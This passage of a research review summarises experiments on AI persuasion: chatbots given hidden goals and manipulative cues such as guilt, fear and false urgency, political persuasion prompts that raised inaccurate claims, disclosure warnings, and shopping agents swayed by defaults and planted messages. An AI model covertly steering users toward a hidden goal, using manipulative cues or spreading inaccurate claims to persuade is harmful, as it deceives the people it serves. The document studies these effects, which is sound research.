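In the investment studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. They then talked to a chatbot that secretly favoured one of the funds, or read cards with the same bias. Afterwards they divided the money again, and could stake a small bonus on their decision. In the health studies, people chose between two made-up supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they chose.

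One version of the chatbot had only the hidden goal. The other also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues, in what Google DeepMind (2026) describes as simulated misuse. Akbulut and colleagues tracked eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
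- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers looked separately at people who already leaned toward the choice the chatbot favored and might become more convinced, and at people who leaned against it and might switch. They also recorded whether people took up a related offer, such as talking to an adviser, and whether they committed money.

Both chatbots influenced people more than the cards did on most of the investment measures. People who already favoured the chatbot's fund were clearly more likely to become more convinced when the chatbot used manipulative cues. The cues made no clear difference to how many people switched sides or staked their bonus. In the health studies, only the chatbot with cues made people switch more often than the cards did, and neither chatbot clearly changed how many people paid for a trial. In the public policy studies, the cues made no clear difference to any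 measure.

Tactics added to the effect of a hidden goal on at least two measures, but the results suggest that any extra effect on spending was modest. If the three subjects had similar numbers of participants, each version of the chatbot talked to about 1,100 people per subject. With that many people, a difference of more than six or seven percentage points in the share who committed money would probably have shown up. The tests on beliefs were less sensitive because each used only some of the participants.

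A chatbot given only a hidden goal was not always persuasive. In the health studies, people who already leaned towards the target supplement were less likely to become more convinced after talking to this chatbot than after reading the cards. This may be because the chatbot brings up side effects when people ask, while a card can't answer questions. The results also varied by country, and India differed from the UK and the US on nearly every measure.

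The chatbot given only a goal was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive people, and the paper doesn't mention such a rule for the chatbot given manipulative cues. Some of the cues' apparent benefit may therefore have come from being free to mislead. The goal-only chatbot's success is also more notable because it shifted investment decisions despite that instruction.

Chatbots that used more manipulation did not reliably influence people more. The researchers used an AI model to look for the eight cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a goal. Using the cues more than three times as often had no clear effect on people's opinions or actions. The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies because they had checked the AI model's accuracy only on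 that subject. In the investment and health studies, where the cues sometimes helped, nobody knows how often the chatbots used them or which ones made the difference.

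## Experiments on which tactics add to political persuasion

Most of the experiments on buying and investing were too small to show whether supplied tactics add anything to a plain instruction. Research on political persuasion is more informative because its samples are far larger and one experiment compared a plain instruction directly with seven alternatives.

### A plain instruction and seven alternatives

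For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults for experiments with 19 AI models and 707 political positions. Most participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

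An effect of 8 points therefore means that average agreement was 8 points higher on the scale, not that 8% of people changed sides. These results aren't directly comparable with the 41-point rise in the share of people choosing a sponsored e-book.

For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each supplied a different tactic, and the "mega" prompt described all six tactics and let the model choose among them. The table shows each prompt's effect across all the experiments. It also shows how many checkable factual claims the models made per conversation in the last experiment, which used only leading commercial models.

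| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt, in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the six tactics | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetoric drawn from British parliamentary debates | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
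| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's core values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The basic prompt shifted opinions by 8.3 points, nearly four-fifths of the 10.6-point shift from the information prompt, which was the most effective tactic. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about half a point, so they show that the information prompt helped, but only modestly.

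Two tactics made the models less persuasive. One was deep canvassing, which comes from human campaigning. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it may work less well for AI if people think a machine has less empathy. A model that uses its first few replies to ask questions also has fewer left for arguments, so a tactic can displace something more persuasive that the model would have done on its own.

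Newer models may not need the information prompt. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also compared a plain prompt with an information prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with the plain prompt was the most persuasive combination. With that prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act. Models with plain prompts tended to mix facts with moral appeals, while those with information prompts relied more on statistics and cited evidence.

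### What conversation, personal data and training add

Holding a conversation added more than any of the prompts did. Reading a 200-word persuasive message shifted opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models shifted them by 2.9 and 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these gains as 41% and 52%, although the GPT-4o figures work out to 48%. Conversations may have done better partly because nine minutes leaves room for more arguments than a 200-word message.

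Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive, despite fears about political microtargeting, which grew after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In later experiments they also used details such as age, education and party to train models or choose their replies. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. The gain may have been small because people reveal a lot about their views in conversation anyway.

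The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. In one, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no clear difference to how persuasive they were. In the other, a separate model learned to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

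This second method helped weaker models most. It added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two openly available models, but only 0.6 to the 9.8-point effect of leading commercial ones. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Its effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, roughly matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Special training may therefore matter most to someone who can't use a leading model, perhaps because its developer blocks political campaigning.

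### More claims, and less accurate ones

Hackenburg and colleagues think information is a key reason for these differences. They measured information density, the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

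The norms prompt is an exception. In the last experiment, it produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. It produced about as many claims as the debate and mega prompts but was two to three points less persuasive than either. The kind of claim seems to matter too, and evidence that a policy works may be more persuasive than evidence that it is popular. Adding claims also has diminishing returns. In the same experiment, the information prompt added 17 claims per conversation but only 2.8 points of persuasion, or about 0.16 points per claim.

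Models became less accurate when they made more claims. To check accuracy, the researchers used an AI model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims accurate with the information prompt and 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly in both experiments that used it.

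The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when given the information prompt and fewer than 10 when given the other prompts. People therefore heard roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims with the information prompt, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims with the others.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model asked for a great many facts soon runs out of well-supported ones and continues with weaker ones, though the experiments didn't test this directly.

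Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personal data. The most persuasive combinations shifted opinions by 15.9 points, nearly twice the average for the basic prompt, though some of that gain comes from using a better model rather than from tactics. With these combinations, 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate.

### Getting people to act

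People can agree with a policy in a survey without doing anything about it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Signing required a name and email address. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

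The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions, though by less. In the first experiment, people gave about 8p more from a bonus of 50p to £4.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few data points, and on a rough calculation, the true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

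The results for the information prompt are stronger evidence that opinions and actions respond differently. In the second experiment it was among the best of the eight strategies at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting signatures:

- Issue information, the same kind of prompt that had worked best on opinions, raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.
- Getting people to commit in small steps, from shared values to an explicit pledge, raised it by 20.6 points.
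- Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.
- Letting the model choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

The remaining strategies, which included appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel if they didn't act, fell between the extremes. Taken together, the differences between strategies were too large to be chance, but no single strategy clearly stood out. Each had about 1,000 participants, so the combined prompt's 2.5-point lead over planning could easily be luck.

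Neither experiment had a group in which the AI received only a plain instruction. In the first, the alternative to the information prompts was a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200, and in the second, every persuasive prompt included a strategy. The results suggest that the choice of tactic has little effect on whether people sign a petition, but they can't show how many people would have signed if the researchers had simply told the model to get signatures.

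The AI changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it increased signing mostly among people who already did. Someone who already agrees doesn't need more facts and may only need encouragement to sign.

### The AI's lead over expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on the same 100-point scale. Their lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers and 8.2 over members of the public.

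For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as theirs. Normally it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, the measured difference in persuasion was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

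Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The researchers offer three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade people a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

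But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, so the debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive on average.

The AI in these opinion experiments used the information prompt. In the 2025 experiments, that prompt increased persuasion by 2.3 points compared with a plain instruction. If the same holds here, an AI with only a plain instruction would still have been more persuasive than the debaters, but by about half as much.

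The researchers also tested AI against canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. People who talked to a canvasser gave the charity 6.6p more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The researchers gave the AI a different tactic for this test, which was to explain what individual donations achieve.

### Is supplying many facts quickly a sophisticated tactic?

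This tactic is about as simple as a tactic can be for the person running the chatbot. It takes a short addition to the prompt and requires no personal data, knowledge of psychology or special training. It still counts as a supplied tactic under the definitions used for the shopping experiments, because the prompt includes instructions on how to persuade.

Carrying out the instruction is much harder. The model has to find dozens of relevant claims, fit them to what the other person has just said and write them up, all in about a second. World-class debaters with weeks of notice couldn't keep up. The AI won people over with arguments, and with far more of them than a person can type, so the results don't support the idea that a minor change in presentation is enough to change political opinions.

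Changing one's mind after hearing new evidence is reasonable if the evidence is sound, but participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders were bad at judging whether it was. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as likely as accurate ones to leave participants feeling they had learned a lot.

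### Ordinary conversation and steered conversation

All of these chatbots were trying to persuade. Most people who ask an AI about politics are talking to one that isn't trying to persuade them, but it may still lean to one side. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether such leanings influence users. Their 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For most proposals, they talked with an AI model for three minutes before saying whether they supported the proposal.

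The researchers picked models that had leaned clearly liberal or conservative on the topic in earlier tests. In ordinary conversations, they told the model only to stay on topic and behave naturally. In steered conversations, they used a short system prompt that simply instructed it to argue for one side.

Ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, with an estimated shift of 0.2 percentage points away from the model's side. Steered conversations moved people towards the model's side by 10.6 points more than ordinary ones did, and steering worked in both political directions.

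The study was large enough to rule out more than a small effect from ordinary conversation. The margin of error allows for a shift of at most about 1.4 percentage points towards the model's side, judging by how the paper converts its other estimates. GPT-4o's default history summaries did shift opinions slightly, but they described events few readers knew much about, whereas most Americans already have views on guns and taxes.

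The models may also not have expressed their leanings. Aldahoul and colleagues had identified those leanings partly from survey questions that required a definite answer. They also collected answers from six sets of models to 883 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT, and a panel of AI judges rated 64% to 81% of each set's answers as neutral. The lack of an effect is therefore good news about ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't show that people would resist a model that openly took sides without being told to.

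### Telling people about the persuasion

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether such a notice protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that used the information prompt. AI had been fairly persuasive on these policies before.

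One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to hide its goal.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

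The label made practically no difference because at least 98% of people realised they were talking to an AI even without it. Seeing the instructions halved the effect. People who saw them argued back more, found the chatbot more manipulative and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind it, but they didn't leave the conversation any sooner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure worked, because everyone in the third group saw all of it.

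A much less specific warning worked about as well in two experiments with 3,208 Americans (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*).

 

Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that AI models can sound confident without being balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. Reading this cut the change in participants' views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. It didn't clearly reduce their general trust in AI.

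In the second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told one group which side the AI would argue for. That worked no better than the general warning, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The 48% figure could be too low or too high. The AI usually argued against people's starting opinion, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway. Some of the change in the group without a warning may have happened without the AI, in which case the warning removed more than half of the real persuasion. On the other hand, people who have just read that AI can manipulate them may not want to admit that it changed their mind. The same concern applies to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

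These results are much better than those for earlier warnings. Warnings about slanted autocomplete had no clear effect on opinions, and neither did telling investors that a chatbot came from their bank. For sponsored e-books, the margin of error rules out the possibility that a label and warning halved the chatbot's 41-point effect. One possible reason is that people can anticipate a political argument and argue back. It is harder to argue with a suggested sentence or a flattering description of a novel, and a reader with no strong preference among five novels has little reason to try.

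### Why steering a purchase may be different

A plain instruction to persuade accounts for most of an AI system's effect on people's opinions. Asking the system to use more facts increases that effect by about a quarter, and giving it personal data increases it by about a twentieth. Several well-known psychological techniques either add nothing to the effect or reduce it.

Choosing a product differs from discussing politics in ways that could make tactics more or less important. Someone discussing immigration usually has a view already, and the chatbot can only add arguments to what they know. A shopping chatbot also describes the alternatives, and the bookselling models played these down without being given any tactics, so tactics have less to add.

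A small push can decide which of several similar books someone buys, but it might move their opinion by only a point or two on a 100-point scale. A large effect on purchases therefore doesn't mean the chatbot was better at changing minds.

Finally, long lists of facts were the best tactic for changing opinions but the least effective at getting people to sign a petition. Buying something is also an action, so such lists may be just as unhelpful for selling headphones to someone who already wants a pair. Unlike petition signers, though, shoppers have to decide which product to buy as well as whether to buy, and facts may still matter for the choice of product.

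## Experiments in which the AI itself is swayed while advising or choosing for a user

In the experiments so far, a chatbot influenced people who could read what it wrote. When an AI agent shops for someone, the way a shop presents its products can also change what that person gets by influencing the agent. If a shop preselects one brand of coffee and the agent leaves it selected, the user receives that brand without having seen the page. The shop has changed only the presentation, and nobody has told the agent to favour any brand.

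Shops could even design such changes only for AI agents. Frey and Ethayarajh call a subtle change a "mecha-nudge" if it influences AI agents without making the page noticeably worse for human shoppers.

### A game with hidden prizes

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared agents with people in a game that psychologists had first run with human players. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in June 2026 as *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*.

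Players choose one of several baskets of prizes. They can see how many points each type of prize is worth, but not how many of each type a basket contains. Each number they look up usually lowers their score by 2 points. If prize A is worth 10 points and prize B is worth 20, a basket with six As and four Bs is worth 60 + 80 = 140 points. A player who looks up two numbers before choosing it scores 136.

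In half the rounds of one experiment, the game offered a default basket that players could accept or decline. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 33% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it around 90% of the time, no different from people. These figures come from the 2025 version, which tested eight models. The final version covers fourteen, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, and several again took the default 99% to 100% of the time, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*.

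Taking the default was a good strategy, though, because it was always the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of their value. People sometimes declined the default, and they earned 161 points on average without it and 175 with it. GPT-4o accepted every default, and its average rose from 163 to 180.

Suggestions are a better test of whether agents follow bad cues, because the game picked the suggested basket at random when it made the suggestion at the start of a round. It also revealed the largest number in that basket for free, so the suggestion carried a little information. People took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99% of the time, compared with 17% expected from choosing blindly among six baskets. Some models earned fewer points as a result. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points. With an early suggestion, no model earned more than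 159, while people's earnings barely changed.

Some models were less compliant than people when the suggestion came after the player had already picked a basket. They switched to the suggested basket only 7% to 13% of the time, while people switched 25% of the time in the final version.

In another version of the game, looking up one type of prize used 1 point instead of 3, which changed incentives as well as presentation. Dolan reports that even when the 1-point information was not the most useful, people chose it 57% of the time and most models chose it 83% to 100% of the time.

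Cherep and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and showed them examples of human play, but neither reliably made the models less sensitive. Models built for long reasoning sometimes came close to human levels of sensitivity, but the researchers estimate that running agents this way would cost 30 to 100 times as much.

### Order, price, ratings and short messages

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, the same group (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) then sent agents to a simulated online shop. Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the basket. Software altered the pages before the agent saw them, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" under a product's name. The researchers tested 17 models, and 30 people each made 50 of the same choices.

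The table shows how much each feature raised or lowered the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects that could be due to chance.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Message added | Message added, same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0* | 5.0* | 9.4* | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2* | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
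| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2* | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4* | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9* | −0.9* | 0.5* | 0.0* |

Much of this isn't bias, because the agents knew nothing about the user's tastes and could reasonably pick the product with the better rating or lower price. The 30 people presumably had tastes of their own, which would make them look less sensitive to ratings, prices and other factors.

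The paper describes agents as more susceptible than people on every dimension, but its results for added messages don't support that. People were tested only on the original product pairs, where a message raised their chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 points. On the same pairs, the effect was smaller for nine of the 17 models and larger for eight. The very large effects, such as 53 points for GPT-5, appear only when the two products have the same rating and price, and people weren't tested on such pairs.

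Most of the messages also gave a reason to buy. The most effective one called the product a top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a better deal if it's true. Agents couldn't check either claim, so a dishonest seller could exploit them, but the same claims from an honest seller would be useful information.

Order is the only change in the table that purely affects presentation. Its effect on agents can be far larger than on human book buyers, for whom first place in a chat added about 7 points, but it isn't consistent. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product shown first. When the products had the same rating, most models favored the one shown second, in some cases by 50 points when the prices matched too. A shop would need to know which model an agent was using before it could use order to influence the agent's choice.

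A short instruction from the user greatly changed how agents responded to nudges. In tests with six of the models, telling the agent that its user doesn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of messages citing experts, while telling it that the user values such recommendations made it follow them nearly every time. Instructions can therefore remove a nudge's effect, at least when they name the right kind of nudge, but they can also have too strong an effect. An agent told that its user was on a tight budget gave price so much weight that other differences hardly mattered.

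### Preselected groceries

Halimeh and colleagues tested a true default in their mock grocery shop. Their 3,600 agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had to buy one of two products in each of six categories. Half the agents had reasoning turned off and half had it set to high. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment to decision models, a newer type of AI that receives a list of possible actions and returns a probability for each. Because decision models don't write text, they are much faster and cheaper than language models.

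In both studies, the shop either preselected the target product or gave it the customer-satisfaction label. Without a nudge, agents should choose the target about half the time.

| Agent | Chose the target, no nudge | Target preselected | Target labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, no reasoning | 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 47% | 99.9% | 82% |
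| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 49% | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 48% | 99.4% | 96% |

Preselection therefore raised the target's share by about 36 to 53 percentage points, compared with an average of 27 for defaults in human studies. Part of that difference probably comes from the task. The user asked the agent to select its "preferred product" and expressed no wishes about milk or pasta. Defaults should be strongest when the chooser has no preference, and keeping the preselected product isn't a mistake if either product would do.

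The decision models may not have compared the products. They picked one action at a time from the clickable elements on the page, and when the shop had already selected a product, it was sensible to move to the next category. This resembles the explanation that people keep defaults to save effort, except that an extra click takes an agent almost no effort.

More reasoning slightly reduced the default's effect, mostly in the larger models, and increased the label's effect, mostly in the smaller ones. An agent that deliberates has more chance to reconsider a preselected product, but also to notice and use a label's claim about customer satisfaction. Following the label is sensible if its claim is true, so the increase to 98% doesn't show that reasoning made agents worse at shopping.

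Classic framing had little effect on Jev, which almost never changed a default. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a gain version and a loss version of a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. It chose the certain option in 100% of responses to the gain version and 97% to the loss version. Among Tversky and Kahneman's students, the same change of wording cut the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points.

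Describing the outcomes as losses still raised the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 points, though usually not enough to make the gamble its top choice. That shift would matter in software that acts automatically only when the model is, say, 80% sure. In a reworded scenario, describing the outcomes as losses lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points, so Jev doesn't simply share the human bias.

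An irrelevant number had a small effect on the sentence Jev gave a shoplifter. Before asking for the sentence, the researchers mentioned the total of two dice. Jev's average sentence was 0.3 months longer after a total of 9 than after a total of 3. In the study of legal professionals that inspired the test, the difference was 2.5 months.

### Advice that favours what already exists

An AI that only gives advice can also pass on a bias in how someone described the options. Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one example, in which a political staffer asks a chatbot about a proposed rule to stop wind turbines while birds migrate. The rule would cut the turbines' emissions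 savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the rule already exists and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each one both as a new policy and as an existing one. That gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new.

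Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes the chatbots as 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. That figure is a ratio of odds, and the chatbots were only about twice as likely to back the policy. The two averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, or (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (34 ÷ 66), so the 7.5 presumably comes from a statistical model that compares like with like across dilemmas.

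Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because changing a policy has drawbacks of its own. A tendency to answer "no" could also explain the results. In the wind-turbine example, a chatbot that answered "no" to every question would reject both the new policy and the repeal. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier study that found this tendency, along with a separate preference for inaction. Asking whether to keep a policy, so that "yes" means no change, would help distinguish a tendency to say "no" from a preference for existing policies.

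Models may also have learned the bias from text about human behaviour. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) found considerable status quo bias when models divided a road-safety budget, the same type of problem that Pilli and Nallur later gave to people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested how reports of human behaviour affect a model's choices. Without a report, ChatGPT weighed losses only about 9% more than gains, but it became more loss-averse after reading a report that people are loss-averse. Whether the report described fewer than 50 people or more than 10,000 made little difference. The added loss aversion shrank but did not disappear when acting on it would lose money.

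The Waterloo team found no strong sign of status quo bias in everyday advice about food or heating. About 40% of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the recommended heating systems were heat pumps. The chatbots were about four times more likely to suggest an electric car to users who said their old car was electric. The researchers call that result tentative. Owning an electric car is also a decent reason to recommend another, since the user may already have a charger.

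### From the AI's choice to the user's

How much of this reaches users depends on how closely they follow the AI. As a rough guide:

change in users' choices = change in the AI's recommendations × effect of a recommendation on users

In the policy dilemmas, describing the policy as existing shifted the chatbots' recommendations by 36 percentage points. If a recommendation to go ahead makes a staffer 30 points more likely to do so, that description would shift staffers' decisions by 0.36 × 0.30, or about 11 points, through the advice alone. The staffers' own status quo bias would add to this. Asking a second chatbot might not help much, because only 6.2% of the variation in answers came from differences between chatbots.

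The second factor varies widely. In Anthropic's experiment with causal-inference specialists, the agent's preferred option changed people's choices by 72 points. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated an AI adviser as more trustworthy and convincing than a human one, yet donated no differently from people who received no advice. Those advisers may not all have recommended the same thing, so their effects could have cancelled out. For an agent that buys without asking, the factor is close to 1 unless the user returns the product.

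None of the experiments on nudged agents included a user who could reject the result. The grocery agents checked their own choices on a summary page before paying. A person would probably notice if an agent bought the wrong laptop, but might not notice the wrong bananas. Even a careful user who sees only the final basket can't tell whether the shop preselected any of the items.

It is also unclear whether newer models will fix the problem. Two models from 2026 showed the same preference for existing policies as the older ones in the Waterloo study, and models of GPT-5.4's generation still kept most grocery defaults. Wynes suggests asking a chatbot for arguments in favour of doing something new, according to Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يؤثر في قراراتك.. دراسة تكشف انحيازا خفيا*, though nobody has shown that this removes the bias.

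A trial registered in April 2026 should give a cleaner comparison between agents and people. In *Agentic Marketing*, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) planned to give 200 Americans and a set of AI models the same pairs of lotteries, in which one lottery is always strictly better. In half the choices, a marketing technique promotes the worse lottery, for example by preselecting it, highlighting it or wording the alternative to make people feel bad about choosing it. Picking the worse lottery is clearly a mistake, unlike keeping the preselected milk, and people have real money at stake. The trial was scheduled for May 2026, but its registry entry lists no results.

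## Experiments and field studies of repeated use

Nearly all the experiments so far lasted a single session, but people often use the same assistant for months. A one-point effect that is gone the next day hardly matters, but it could matter a great deal if it returned with every conversation, or if part of it lasted after each one and added up.

### What repetition can do

Suppose an assistant fills a customer's grocery basket every week and always preselects the same brand of coffee. If preselection makes the customer 20 percentage points more likely to end up with that brand, the effect repeats each week and adds up to about ten extra packs per customer over a year (0.2 × 52). The customer doesn't have to remember last week's order or think any better of the coffee, because the assistant ticks the box again each time.

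The assistant could instead argue once that this coffee is the best, but the argument can influence later orders only if the customer remembers it or keeps the good impression it made. Several such arguments can add up to a larger change of opinion, but the effect of each starts to fade when the conversation ends.

Repetition can also weaken a cue. A customer who sees "Only two left" every week, and never finds the coffee sold out, will probably start to ignore the message. Repeated use can build or erode trust in the assistant, which affects how people respond to its other suggestions. Someone who likes the preselected coffee may stop checking the rest of the basket, while someone who has had a few bad surprises may check every item.

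An AI agent that keeps no record of earlier sessions can't become less responsive to a cue over repeated sessions or learn from past purchases that a shop is unreliable. The strong default effects in the experiments with grocery-buying agents should therefore recur every week until the user steps in or the developer changes the model.

### Defaults that stay in force

Some defaults, such as a search engine or a pension contribution, stay in place until someone changes them, so their influence depends on how many people ever change them.

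*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,354 American computer users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months. The researchers offered one group $10 to make Microsoft's Bing their default search engine for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. After that, they were free to switch back, but nobody reminded them to.

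Among people who accepted the $10, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. If people had kept leaving at the first week's rate, its share would have been below 3% after two months. Of those still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. So roughly one in five of the people who took the money were still using Bing two months later out of inertia.

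Using Bing also changed what some people wanted. When the researchers asked a group of Google users to choose a default, only 1.2% picked Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose. Of the 58% who had switched, a third kept Bing, which is about 19% of everyone who received the offer. Most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. A default can therefore change people's preferences by getting them to try a product, without anyone arguing for it.

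Asking people to choose again made a large difference. In the group that was paid for two days and not asked again, about 49% of those offered the payment were still using Bing after two weeks (60% of the 81% who accepted). The 30-point gap between the two groups is only a rough measure of inertia, since the researchers paid them for different periods, but it fits their estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive.

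Making Bing worse had little effect on how much people used it. For some participants, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results, putting the most relevant ones last on the page. These participants rated Bing's quality lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be chance, and the margin of error rules out one of much more than 9 points.

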